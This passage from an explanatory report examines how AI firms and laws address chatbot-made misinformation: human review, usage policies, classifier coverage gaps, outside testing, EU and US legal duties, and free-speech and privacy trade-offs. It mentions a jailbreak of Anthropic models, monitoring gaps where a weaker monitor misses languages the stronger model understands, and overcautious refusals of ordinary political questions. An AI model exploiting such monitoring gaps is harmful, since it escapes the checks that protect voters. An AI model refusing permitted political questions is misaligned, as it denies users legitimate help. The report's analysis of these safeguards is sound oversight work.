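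Human reviewers can notice things that software overlooks, such as a supposed local reporter who gets the name of the town wrong. In its policy for the 2024 elections, Anthropic said it would warn users who broke the rules and suspend them in extreme cases, with careful human review to prevent false positives. Reviewers need to know the language and the local politics, and they need time to investigate. Review is also slow, so an account's owner may have published everything the campaign needed before a reviewer closes the account.

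### Who requires these checks

Most of the rules come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's policy bans deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political debate, and misleading information about voting. Penalties range from slower service to permanent loss of access, according to ConductAtlas' *Electoral Integrity and Political Influence Restrictions*. OpenAI also bans efforts to discourage people from voting. Its new advertising business won't carry political ads this election cycle, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*.

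Naming such categories is useful because developers train classifiers from written lists, and a category left off the list gets no examples. Policies should name health deception as well as election deception. An explicit ban would give an AI company clear grounds to cut off a developer who set up a chatbot to give false medical answers, as Modi and colleagues did in their test.

A company can also drop a category of risk from its assessments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it assesses (Fortune, 2025). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that the company might deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. Usage rules mostly take effect once people are using a model, so they can't replace testing before release.

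A classifier works only where it is turned on. For 11 months, Anthropic ran its bioweapon classifiers on its public products but not on 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The differences between fast and slow modes in the Brennan Center's tests were a smaller case of the same problem, and Ahmed reports that OpenAI has since fixed the one in ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute warns of a similar gap between languages, since a capable model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Companies could find many of these gaps by running the same tests in every mode, language and channel before each release.

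Outside testing is mostly voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems since 2023, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Anthropic has also worked with ISD to test for election misuse. But outsiders usually can't examine the whole system. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 when it came out, because its classifiers refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

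Companies are getting better at testing themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as its bug bounty participants do. That comparison concerned biological weapons, not misinformation. The public can also learn little from an internal test unless the company publishes the failures as well as the successes. Anthropic's disclosure of the contractor gap is a good example, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves.

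Laws are beginning to require some of this. Bengio and colleagues found at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few government frameworks, mostly about transparency and risk assessment. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report found that risk management is becoming a legal requirement in only a few places. The table lists the main duties relevant to misinformation, except labelling.

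| Law | Who it covers | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large AI developers | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
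| US Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (proposed) | People who distribute content | Do not knowingly spread materially deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates |

The California act covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover a false election story. The American bill, which OpenAI supports, would apply to the person who spreads a fake and not to the company whose tool made it. The EU's two laws come closest to covering misinformation, but they require companies to manage risks in general and don't limit how often a chatbot may write fake news.

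Governments can move quickly when they consider a failure serious enough. In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models led the United States to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. No comparable sanction followed the tests in which chatbots forged election memos and news broadcasts.

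### Free speech, privacy and cost

Wrongful refusals would most affect people who work with falsehoods for good reasons, such as a satirist inventing a speech, a reporter quoting a hoax to expose it, or a researcher requesting sample propaganda to test a detector. An overcautious filter could also block ordinary voters' questions. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots to research the election in the week before the 2024 vote. In its experiments, chatbots raised belief in accurate political information and lowered belief in misinformation about as much as web searches did. Refusing political questions would therefore deprive voters of a mostly helpful source.

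Companies can avoid much of this harm by reviewing flagged material instead of blocking it. They can also give trusted users more freedom. Anthropic lets biologists and security specialists apply for looser filters, and it already considers "account trust signals" when adjusting some classifiers. A similar scheme could help newsrooms and universities, but an AI company would then decide who counts as a journalist, and the scheme would not help anonymous satirists.

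The objection that companies and governments shouldn't decide what is true is harder to answer. Companies have made confident mistakes, and fact-checkers can disagree or change their minds. Governments have an interest in calling their critics liars, and some already have fake news laws they could use to do it. The danger grows as more people get their news through a handful of chatbots, because one bad rule could then affect millions of conversations.

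The best response is to block only what a company can judge without ruling on a disputed question. An election office can confirm whether a polling date is right. A company can forbid forged letterheads, invented bylines and networks of fake accounts without deciding whether a tax policy is good or a politician is honest. It can also publish its rules and let users appeal. Anthropic is working with three groups, including the think tank The Future of Free Speech, to review how its models handle political conversations. The drawback of blocking so little is that the false story about the bribe would often get through, and reporters, courts and voters would have to correct it.

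Account monitoring also requires a company to keep and analyse private conversations, which may include medical worries or the name of a reporter's source. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to accept 30 days' storage of their prompts and the model's answers, and some professional testers withheld their own prompts as a result. Ordinary users with something sensitive to discuss may do the same.

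Reviewers can read fewer conversations if they start from automated summaries, a method that Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. But software still has to process every conversation, and the company can still open the originals. Short storage periods and strict limits on who may look would help, though users have to trust the company on both unless an outsider can check.

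The extra computing that classifiers require is the weakest objection to them, now that Anthropic has cut it from 23.7% to about 1%. Self-assessment also adds little computing, because the model has already processed the conversation it is assessing. Checks that rely on people cost much more. A company that wants to catch false stories in 50 languages has to pay reviewers who understand each country's politics, and somebody has to pay the fact-checkers whose work fills the databases.
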